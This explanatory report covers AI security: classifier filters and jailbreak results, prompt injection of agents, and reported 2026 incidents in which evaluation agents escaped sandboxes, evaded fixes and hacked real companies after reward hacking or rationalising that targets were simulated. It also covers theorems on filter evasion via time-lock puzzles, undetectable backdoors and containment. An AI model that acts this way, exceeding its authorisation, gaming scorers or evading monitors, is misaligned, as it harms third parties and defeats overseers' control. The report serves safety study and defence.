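Part of the improvement in biology probably comes from filters that work separately from the model. Anthropic's researchers describe one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case allowed and forbidden. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what counts as harmful and what is permissible. For example, it might allow questions about how vaccines work but forbid questions about making a virus spread more easily. They then used the list to generate many artificial examples and trained the classifiers on them.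 If a new danger appears, they can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

One classifier checks what the user types, and a second checks the model's answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut the answer off partway. A user may get a disguised question past the first classifier, but a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information, which the second classifier may catch. The first classifier also blocks attempts to get around the second.

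Anthropic reported in February 2025 that 86% of attack prompts in an automated test succeeded against a model without classifiers, while 4.4% succeeded against the same model with them. The protected model refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing power. Outsiders had earlier spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a stricter prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

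A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presented a successor to the first design. The original classifiers checked the answer without the question, so they could miss answers that are harmful only as a reply to a particular question. The new ones check the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

That takes more computing power, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per exchange, the expensive one costs 50, and 2% of exchanges go on to the second stage. The average cost is then 2 units (1 + 0.02 × 50) instead of 50. The researchers also added linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that work on the model's own internal activity and so cost little to run. Altogether, the system needed one fortieth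 of the computing power of a version that ran the expensive check on everything. (That is a comparison with the researchers' own baseline, so it can't be applied to the 23.7% for the first system.)

The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Most of those refusals must have been mistakes if dangerous requests are as rare as they seem to be. In 10 million requests, the system would refuse 5,000. If 10 of the 10 million came from people with serious plans, at least 4,990 of the refusals would affect harmless users. A refusal does these users very little harm, but a developer would need to review each case far more carefully before banning users or reporting them to the police.

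In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker got this system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Some may have got good answers to a few questions, which would not count as a success by this measure but could still help someone. The classifiers also protect only against what the constitution lists, so a filter built to stop weapons would not stop a fraudster from making a convincing fake invoice.

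### Hijacked agents

In a hijacking, the user is innocent and the attack arrives in something the agent reads. This is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email or web page it has just opened as one sequence of tokens. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Developers can mark where the web page begins and train the model to ignore commands inside it. The model usually does, but this is learned behavior, and nothing in the mechanism stops a sentence on the page from influencing the prediction in the same way as a sentence from the user.

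David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and for years attackers could type such commands into an ordinary field on a website and have the database carry them out. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can never treat the text as a command. David C sees no way to do the same for a language model, which does not distinguish between commands and the user's text.

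David C advises limiting what a hijacked agent could do. One rule he recommends is that an agent reading someone's text should have only the permissions that person would have. The bank's coding agent from the first section would then have no access to passwords while it reads a stranger's documentation. The drawback is that this makes an assistant much less useful. Customers want an agent that can read a supplier's invoice and then pay it, which the rule forbids unless a human or some fixed piece of software steps in. David C accepts this consequence. He writes that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

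OpenAI came to much the same conclusion two weeks later about ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and compared the problem to scams on the web. Security researchers had shown within weeks of the browser's launch in October that a few words in a document could change the agent's behaviour. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable.

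A company has little to gain from admitting that its new product has a flaw it can't fix, so the statement deserves some weight. But OpenAI drew a more hopeful conclusion from it than the NCSC did. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reward and penalty, that searches for ways to hijack the browser so that engineers can block them before real attackers use them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, OpenAI expects this to "materially reduce real-world risk over time" and to make attacks more expensive.

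Constant patching and strict permissions can both help. Patching protects against the attacks that OpenAI's own attacker has found, but someone who finds a new one can do whatever the agent is allowed to do. Strict permissions limit the damage from such an attack.

Few public measurements show how often hijacking works, and most come from the developers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that about 1% of attacks in an internal test still succeeded against its best-protected browser agent, and called that a meaningful risk. If the same rate held in ordinary use, an attacker whose text reached 10,000 such agents could expect to hijack about 100 of them.

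### How OpenAI's agents got out

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents exceeding their authority without any attacker. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research model could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, because a filter that blocks hacking would also hide how good a model is at it. The agents worked in closed environments, but they could download software packages from an internal server that could reach the internet.

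The trouble began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the package server on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May, agents had used the server to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the managers who later dealt with the security problem didn't realise how significant it was.

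On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, discovered that someone had gained administrator rights, closed the gaps it could find and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents accessed the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

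Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI linked the attack to the agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about its own network, where agents had meanwhile gained full control of a research cluster.

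OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to several habits the models had learned, above all cheating and an unwillingness to give up. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up about 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. During training, agents had earned rewards for answers they got by probing their surroundings, and the research model did this more often as training went on.

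The attack didn't help the agents. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, and kept going for days because they thought the scorer would check their method, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

Some agents refused to join in. One called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and left. Another hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on Hugging Face, until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. This is close to prompt injection, because the agent treated text from a party with no authority over it as an instruction, although no human had planted the text.

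OpenAI did not run its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI produced both figures itself, after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when so many agents are running. If 1,000 would otherwise have attacked, 10 still would, and in July a single agent found a way out and told the rest.

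### Anthropic, Meta and Google check their own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers, had provided the test environments. The environments were meant to be closed, and Anthropic had told the models that they were, but a misunderstanding left the machines connected to the internet.

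Meta and Google had the same problem with the same supplier. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that Meta's case was the "exact same" fault and "did not involve a sandbox escape". *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of its case from Irregular at the end of July. Google told the three companies, but saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage. The Wall Street Journal made the incidents public in September.

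| Developer and model | Way out | What the model did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents broke out through unknown flaws in software | Took over servers at Hugging Face and copied private data | Some agents withdrew, others carried on |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Connection left open | Took passwords and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | It carried on |
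| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Connection left open | Published harmful software that ran on 15 systems | It decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Anthropic: internal test model | Connection left open | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |
| Meta: Muse Spark | Connection left open | Exploited a weakness and changed a company's internal system | Meta had not said by early August |
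| Google: Gemini | Connection left open | Logged in to three companies with guessed or exposed passwords | It stopped, according to Google |

An open connection explains how a model reached the internet, but the last column is more useful for understanding what it did next. Gemini and Anthropic's internal model stopped, though only after breaking in, so their cases are mainly failures of the environment. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and continued, so its case is also a failure of restraint. OpenAI's agents had no open connection and made their own way out, and several wrote that they were probably exceeding their task.

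Mythos 5's behavior is harder to classify. It reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. A model that honestly believes it is in an exercise is doing what the exercise requires when it attacks. But a person who had gone to as much trouble as Mythos 5 did would probably have begun to wonder whether it really was an exercise, as Anthropic concedes.

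Anthropic's first incident dates from April and Google's from May, but neither company knew until late July. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered hadn't noticed anything by the time the company called them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Both developers could have truthfully reported no known failures in June, but only because nobody had looked for them.

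The list has probably grown since. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

### Bad engineering or bad behaviour?

Anthropic considers its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The models were told to attack and falsely assured that everything they could reach was part of the task. The remedies are therefore fairly ordinary. Testers can check the connections before a test, watch the logs during it and tell the model which systems are off limits. Google similarly denied that Gemini had acted against its training.

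Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, argued for this view in general terms well before the incidents. His favourite comparison is with jet engines, which engineers made reliable through decades of careful refinement, without first solving jet engine safety in the abstract. He expects AI to become reliable in the same way.

OpenAI, which had the most serious incident, judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company's own findings support that judgment, and it calls the incident a "warning shot". Training had rewarded the models for the habits that let them escape, and some agents identified the attack as probably unauthorised but went ahead with it. Financial Express' *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network* reports a case from the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, during a hacking test with reduced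 safety restrictions, invented online identities and sent deceptive emails to real software developers to complete its task.

Both sides agree that the test environments were poor, but they disagree about whether better ones would be enough. OpenAI's experience in early July suggests that they wouldn't. Its engineers rebuilt the package server, removed the passwords the agents had used and blocked the routes they knew about, but agents found another route within a day of the restart. LeCun's comparison with jet engines works well for the connection that someone at Irregular should have closed, but less well for OpenAI's case, because jet engines don't look for ways around a repair.

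Someone who favours the engineering view could argue, perhaps correctly, that OpenAI left out a layer, because a monitor would have caught the agents in time. But the company also concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and a capable agent could try to get around a monitor too. When the other layers fail, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own behaviour.

Only the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped by itself, which is some encouraging evidence that newer models may be learning to recognise a real target and leave it alone. Anthropic warns against reading much into this, since three accidents are not a controlled experiment. OpenAI's research model was also new, and it behaved worst of all.

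### Theft of weights

Outsiders know much less about how well AI companies can prevent theft. Companies publish the level of security they aim for, on RAND's scale or their own, but hardly ever publish how their defences performed in tests.

The known leaks of model weights came from people who had received them legitimately. In March 2023, someone put Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. No frontier developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder took the weights of its best model from its own servers.

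A lack of public reports of stolen model weights is weak evidence that the weights are safe. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied discussions of its technology, though apparently not its models. OpenAI told its staff, but the public only learned of the breach from a newspaper more than a year later. A company whose weights were stolen would have even stronger reasons to keep quiet, and it might not know about the theft if the thief were careful.

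The July incident gave outsiders a rare look at how OpenAI stored its models. The company does not report that its agents took any weights, but they gained administrator rights over a research cluster and credentials for the service where the company keeps passwords and keys for its cloud systems. OpenAI responded by moving the saved versions of the research model into restricted storage, deleting the copies from the places where researchers had kept them, and starting to change the keys. So before July, copies of a model that could break into hardened systems were stored with less protection than the company now thinks appropriate. Researchers need weights for their daily work, but each copy they make increases the risk of theft.

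A competitor can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Google announced in February 2026 that "commercially motivated" actors had tried this with Gemini, in one case with more than 100,000 prompts. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) notes that this information comes from Google's own regular report on threats to its products, which tends to present the company as both victim and hero. Access controls and encryption don't prevent this kind of copying, because the imitator uses the model much as a paying customer would. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it runs on the imitator's computers, without Google's filters.

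### Hours without a break-in

Attacks on the best-protected AI systems now take hours of expert work instead of minutes, but none of these systems has withstood every attack. The closest is Anthropic's newer filter, which nobody fully broke in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. Such results can change quickly. Nobody fully broke the prototype of the filter's predecessor in 3,000 hours, but Anthropic then adjusted the system to refuse fewer harmless requests and, in February 2025, invited the public to attack it. Within a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

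## Can mathematics guarantee security, or rule it out?

A system that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against the next one. A mathematical proof could in principle settle whether a system is secure, because it covers every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of. Some researchers have looked for proofs that securing advanced AI is impossible, and others for ways to build AI systems with guaranteed security.

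### No checker works for every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, such as never deleting the payment database. A behavioural property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. The theorem covers all such properties except trivial ones, which are those that every program has or that no program has.

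Suppose someone offers the bank from the first section a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it will ever delete the database. An engineer could write a program that runs any chosen calculation in isolation and deletes the database when the calculation ends. The program deletes the database only if the calculation ends, so the checker would also reveal whether any given calculation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

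Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Consider a program with three steps:

1. Read the requested amount.
2. If it is more than $100, change it to $100.
3. Pay the amount.

This program never pays more than $100. Every request is either for $100 or less, in which case the program pays it unchanged, or for more, in which case the second step reduces it.

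A second program tests the odd numbers one by one and pays out $1 million if it finds a perfect one, meaning a number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors (as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3). To know whether the program will ever pay, the bank would have to settle a question that has occupied mathematicians for centuries. But the bank doesn't need to know, because it can refuse to run any program that nobody has proved safe. This rule would turn away some harmless programs, as do many checking tools that programmers use every day, because they reject whatever they can't confirm.

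The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so in principle someone could watch it to see which happens. This helps little in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They conclude that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but that developers can construct provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. They therefore favor building alignment into a system's architecture instead of adding it to a finished model. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that any system built this way would be as useful as a frontier model.

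### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known use of these ideas in AI safety is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They imagine a gatekeeper that examines a superintelligent program and the state of the world, stops the program if it would harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. Their proof works like the one about the database. They build a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then harms people. To always judge this program correctly, a gatekeeper would have to determine whether any given calculation ends, which no program can do, so no such gatekeeper can exist.

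The proof assumes that the superintelligence can run any program, that its input may be as complex as the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms humans. It also defines containment as stopping everything harmful while permitting everything harmless, so a gatekeeper that stops every program does not qualify. The theorem therefore does not rule out containment that also blocks some harmless programs, which would sacrifice some of the system's benefits.

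In a 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. That judgement about usefulness may be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it. They also point out that people run billions of programs on their phones without any proof of safety. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, argues that the theorem does not rule out practical work on safety.

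One example in the preprint is the search for the "busy beaver", the simple machine of a given size that runs longest before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, mostly of amateurs, settled every remaining five-state machine and checked the proof with a computer. The five-state busy beaver runs for 47,176,870 steps, as researchers had suspected since 1989. The theorem does not rule out such a proof, which only had to cover one finite list of machines.

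The containment rule for the coding agent is even easier to enforce, because a filter that blocks every connection to an outside computer doesn't have to predict what the agent will do or whether that would be harmful.

### Rare behaviour that training leaves behind

Other results concern language models directly. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back, and longer prompts can make it more and more likely.

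They treat the model as a mixture of a good part and a bad part, and assume training has reduced the bad part to a tiny share. A prompt gives the model evidence about which part should continue the text. Suppose the odds of the bad part start at one in a million, and each sentence of the attacker's prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good part. After six such sentences the odds are even (10^−6 × 10^6 = 1), and after eight they are 100 to 1 in favour of the bad part. If further training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only three more sentences.

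The theorem holds only if the two parts differ enough for sentences to tell them apart, the model accepts a long enough prompt, and nothing else intervenes. It proves that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Real models may not divide neatly into two parts. Still, the result fits with the UK AI Security Institute's finding of universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and it is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone. A developer could also limit the length of conversations, filter them, or remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model has less to reveal.

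### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, no efficient filter can recognise every harmful prompt. Their proof assumes the filter has less computing power than the model it guards. This is normally the case, because a filter that used as much computing power as the model would roughly double the computation needed for every answer.

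An attacker can exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes a fixed amount of calculation to open. Extra computers don't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose the filter runs for one second on each prompt, while the model may reason for a minute. The attacker locks a forbidden request in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to open. The filter has only meaningless characters to check, but the model opens the puzzle and answers the request. Checking the answer as well may not help if the attacker has asked for it in a code the filter can't read.

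The theorem assumes that such puzzles are secure, and it shows that vulnerable models exist, not that every commercial model would solve the puzzle and obey. A developer could also block all text that the filter can't read, but would then refuse some legitimate work with encrypted or encoded data. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come entirely from filters outside the model. The theorem doesn't cover the linear probes in Anthropic's newer system, because they read the model's internal activity. Testing would be needed to find out whether they catch a request hidden this way.

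### Backdoors that no test can find

The saboteur in the first section altered a model so that it would misbehave later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can hide such a change from any realistic inspection. The paper studies classifiers, such as one that decides whether a bank should approve a loan.

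Their first method uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The saboteur adds a small component that looks for a valid signature hidden in the input. If it finds one, the model gives whatever answer the saboteur wants. Otherwise the model behaves normally. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so even a lifetime of testing could fail to reveal it. She might notice the extra component if she could read the model's code. A second method, which works for some simple kinds of network, hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

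Both methods depend on cryptographic assumptions, and the second has not been shown to work for large language models. But even the first is a serious problem for an AAL-1 audit, in which the auditor mainly sends questions to a finished model. Auditors who want to rule out sabotage have to examine how the developer trained the model and who could interfere. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that for certain simple tasks, a user can instead neutralise a backdoor without finding it.

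### Do these results add up to "uncontrollable"?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a much broader conclusion in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he argues from results in several fields that humans can't fully control advanced AI. He also thinks that anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it, and that nobody has.

One of his arguments is a paradox. If someone tells a perfectly obedient AI "Disobey!", it can't obey without disobeying. This shows that no system can carry out every sentence in the form of an order. But a machine that follows all orders except self-contradictory ones would be controllable enough for any practical purpose.

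Yampolskiy also argues that humans can't predict exactly how a more intelligent system will pursue its goals. This is plausible, but safety may not require such predictions. Nobody can foresee a strong chess program's moves, or they could play as well as it does. Its opponents can still be certain that it won't move a rook diagonally, because separate software rejects illegal moves.

The theorems support the narrower claims that no method can certify all AI systems without ever making a mistake or rejecting a safe one, and that refusal training, filters that use little compute, and tests of a finished model each have gaps that more effort won't fully close. They don't prove that every possible advanced system is unsafe. Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof is stronger, because failing to prove that control is impossible doesn't make a particular system safe.

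### A kernel with a proof

The best evidence that proofs can protect real software comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof, with every step checked by computer, that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as a mathematical specification describes. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes and never writes past the end of a block of memory, an error hackers have long exploited.

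The proof took about 11 person-years, plus another 9 or so for the tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2. Verification found 144 defects beyond the 16 that earlier use of the kernel had uncovered. At the same rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines, would take about 38,000 person-years.

In 2009 the proof still assumed that the compiler that translates C for the machine, 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors and proved that programs can't change or read data they have no permission for. The proof about reading doesn't cover information that leaks through timing. This gap became important in 2018, when researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that use the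 timing of ordinary processors to steal secrets.

Within those limits, the results have been good. In a US defence project, professional attackers got control of one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer, and seL4 kept them from reaching the rest. A similar kernel could confine an AI agent no matter how intelligent the agent was. But it would enforce only the permissions engineers had chosen. Even a perfect kernel would have let OpenAI's agents connect to the package server through which they escaped, because OpenAI had allowed that connection.

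### World model, specification, verifier

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to extend this approach to AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they call it "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that matches humans at most mental work). They argue that a sufficiently intelligent system could get around any ordinary defence but could not do what is mathematically impossible.

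Their plan relies on the fact that a proof may take years to find, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system write both a program and a proof that the program is safe. If the checker rejected the proof, nobody would run the program. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose chips that work only when given a proof that a stated condition holds.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned such ideas into a general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system can affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of a violation is below one in a million per year.

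For the coding agent, the world model might describe the test computers, their cables and the filter between them and the internet. The specification would be that no data leaves except to approved addresses, and the verifier would check the filter's code. If someone plugged in a cable missing from the world model, which is in effect what happened when Irregular left its test machines online, the proof would still be valid but would no longer guarantee that data went only to approved addresses.

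Dalrymple and colleagues want developers above some threshold of risk or capability to be required to show, with high confidence, that their systems are safe. They compare this requirement to the standards for critical infrastructure, and they think systems with safety guarantees could stay competitive with those without them.

### Proofs about neural networks

Verifying a filter, which a programmer wrote line by line to do something definite, is very different from verifying a neural network, whose weights nobody wrote. The table shows how far verification of networks has come.

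| Network | Size | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu | 45 networks with 300 units each | Simple rules about its advice, such as when it must not tell the pilot that all is clear |
| VGG-16 image classifier, used in a yearly verification contest | About 138 million weights | For some pictures, very slight changes don't alter the label |
| Small transformer (the design behind language models) | One layer | A minimum accuracy at picking the largest of a few numbers |
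| Frontier language model | Hundreds of billions of weights or more, by outside estimates | Nothing comparable |

Size is one obstacle. Each unit in ACAS Xu is either active or inactive, so a network of 300 units has 2^300 possible patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking them all by splitting the problem into cases only where necessary, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

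The proved properties in the table are all easy to write down. "The label stays the same" is a precise statement about numbers, and so is a rule about an aircraft's distance and speed. Nobody has an equally precise version of "the answer gives no real help with a weapon", and faster computers won't solve that problem.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) obtained the result for the small transformer by first working out how the network solves its task. The better they understood the network, the shorter they could make the proof. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that researchers can extract readable algorithms from networks and verify those instead, but so far the approach has worked only for a task that is very easy to program.

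### Guarding the agent from outside

Developers can prove something about the software around a model instead of proving anything about the model itself. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that read untrusted text. Its design, CaMeL, could handle the supplier's invoice from the previous section.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the invoice, finds the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the invoice and fills in those two values. An instruction hidden in the invoice, such as "also send me the customer list", can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without access to the invoice.

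A fraudulent invoice could still supply the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a special interpreter that records where each value came from. The company might have a rule that account numbers taken from documents must match its register of suppliers. If the number doesn't match, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks a human. The rule is ordinary code, so an attacker can't get around it with persuasive text.

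On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an agent without them. CaMeL also needed almost three times as many tokens. For a bank, 7 more failed tasks in 100 and a higher computing bill seem modest drawbacks, but a company whose agents only summarise the news may not want to accept them.

CaMeL protects an agent's actions better than the text it writes. If the invoice contains a false claim about the delivery date, the agent may repeat the claim in a summary, and rules about payments won't prevent that. Someone also has to write and update the rules, and if they are too strict, users will get so many approval requests that they stop reading them. The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter has no bugs. Even so, CaMeL gives the security official David C much of what he asked for, because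 it limits the damage from an attack without requiring the model to recognise it.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Andrew Dickson raised the most thorough objections to the wider programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argues that proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the physical world only as far as the model of it is accurate. The dangers that worry people most involve biology, human behaviour and whole societies, which nobody can model nearly as precisely as a proof requires. Even with a perfect model, someone would still have to measure the starting conditions.

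No one can prove, for example, that a machine that makes DNA to order will never produce anything harmful. The proof would require knowing how each possible sequence behaves in a cell, how the cell affects a body, and how an infection spreads through a population, which biologists can't calculate.

Proponents reply that we could prove something easier, namely that the machine will make only sequences that a competent authority has approved and digitally signed. The proof would then concern the machine's software and locks, much like the proof of seL4. This would be a real guarantee, but the people approving the sequences would still have to judge which ones are dangerous. If they signed a dangerous one by mistake, the machine would make it even though the proof was correct.

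Proponents can also build uncertainty into the world model. For example, a bridge engineer can assume a load heavier than any she expects and prove that the bridge will hold it, without predicting every lorry. This works well when harm increases with something measurable, such as weight, speed or the number of network connections. It is much harder to define a worst case for the harm a persuasive chatbot might do to a lonely user.

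Dickson also doubted that AI would make the necessary modelling feasible in time. Results from 2026 suggest that he was too pessimistic about proofs, though not yet about models of the world. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, OpenAI and Anthropic published claimed solutions to a major computer science problem in October, both in ordinary language and in Lean, a system that lets a computer check each step. If AI can write such proofs, the 11 person-years for a kernel could shrink considerably. But Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended, the same difficulty Dickson sees in specifying harm.

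For now, proofs are most useful where engineers can define the danger in terms of software, such as which program may read a file, which account may receive money, or which computer an agent may contact. That makes the shared containment rule a good candidate for proof and the biology clause a poor one.

### When the assumptions of cryptography weaken

In cryptography, a security guarantee can fail even when its proof is correct. Cryptographers typically prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem thought to be hard. RSA, one of the oldest widely used schemes, depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, but nobody has proved that this is difficult. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) explains that people trust most modern encryption simply because decades of attempts to break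 it have failed.

AI systems began to make such attempts in 2026. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

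The claimed solution that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Many researchers had proved theorems that assume it. Daniel Lokshtanov, a professor in California, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look if the claim was right. NDTV noted that independent experts had not yet verified the claim and that it didn't directly break any encryption.

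On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. Two new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattice problems to resist quantum computers. One of the papers described a quantum attack on the structured lattices that both standards use. At the sizes in use, it is slower than attacks that were already hopeless. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that even 2^1,000 operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* adds that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers judged the attack far short of breaking either standard.

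The attack means that enlarging the individual structured blocks in these schemes would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had thought. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead use more blocks of the same size, which avoids this weakness for now. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), whose title quotes a cryptocurrency executive annoyed by the alarm.

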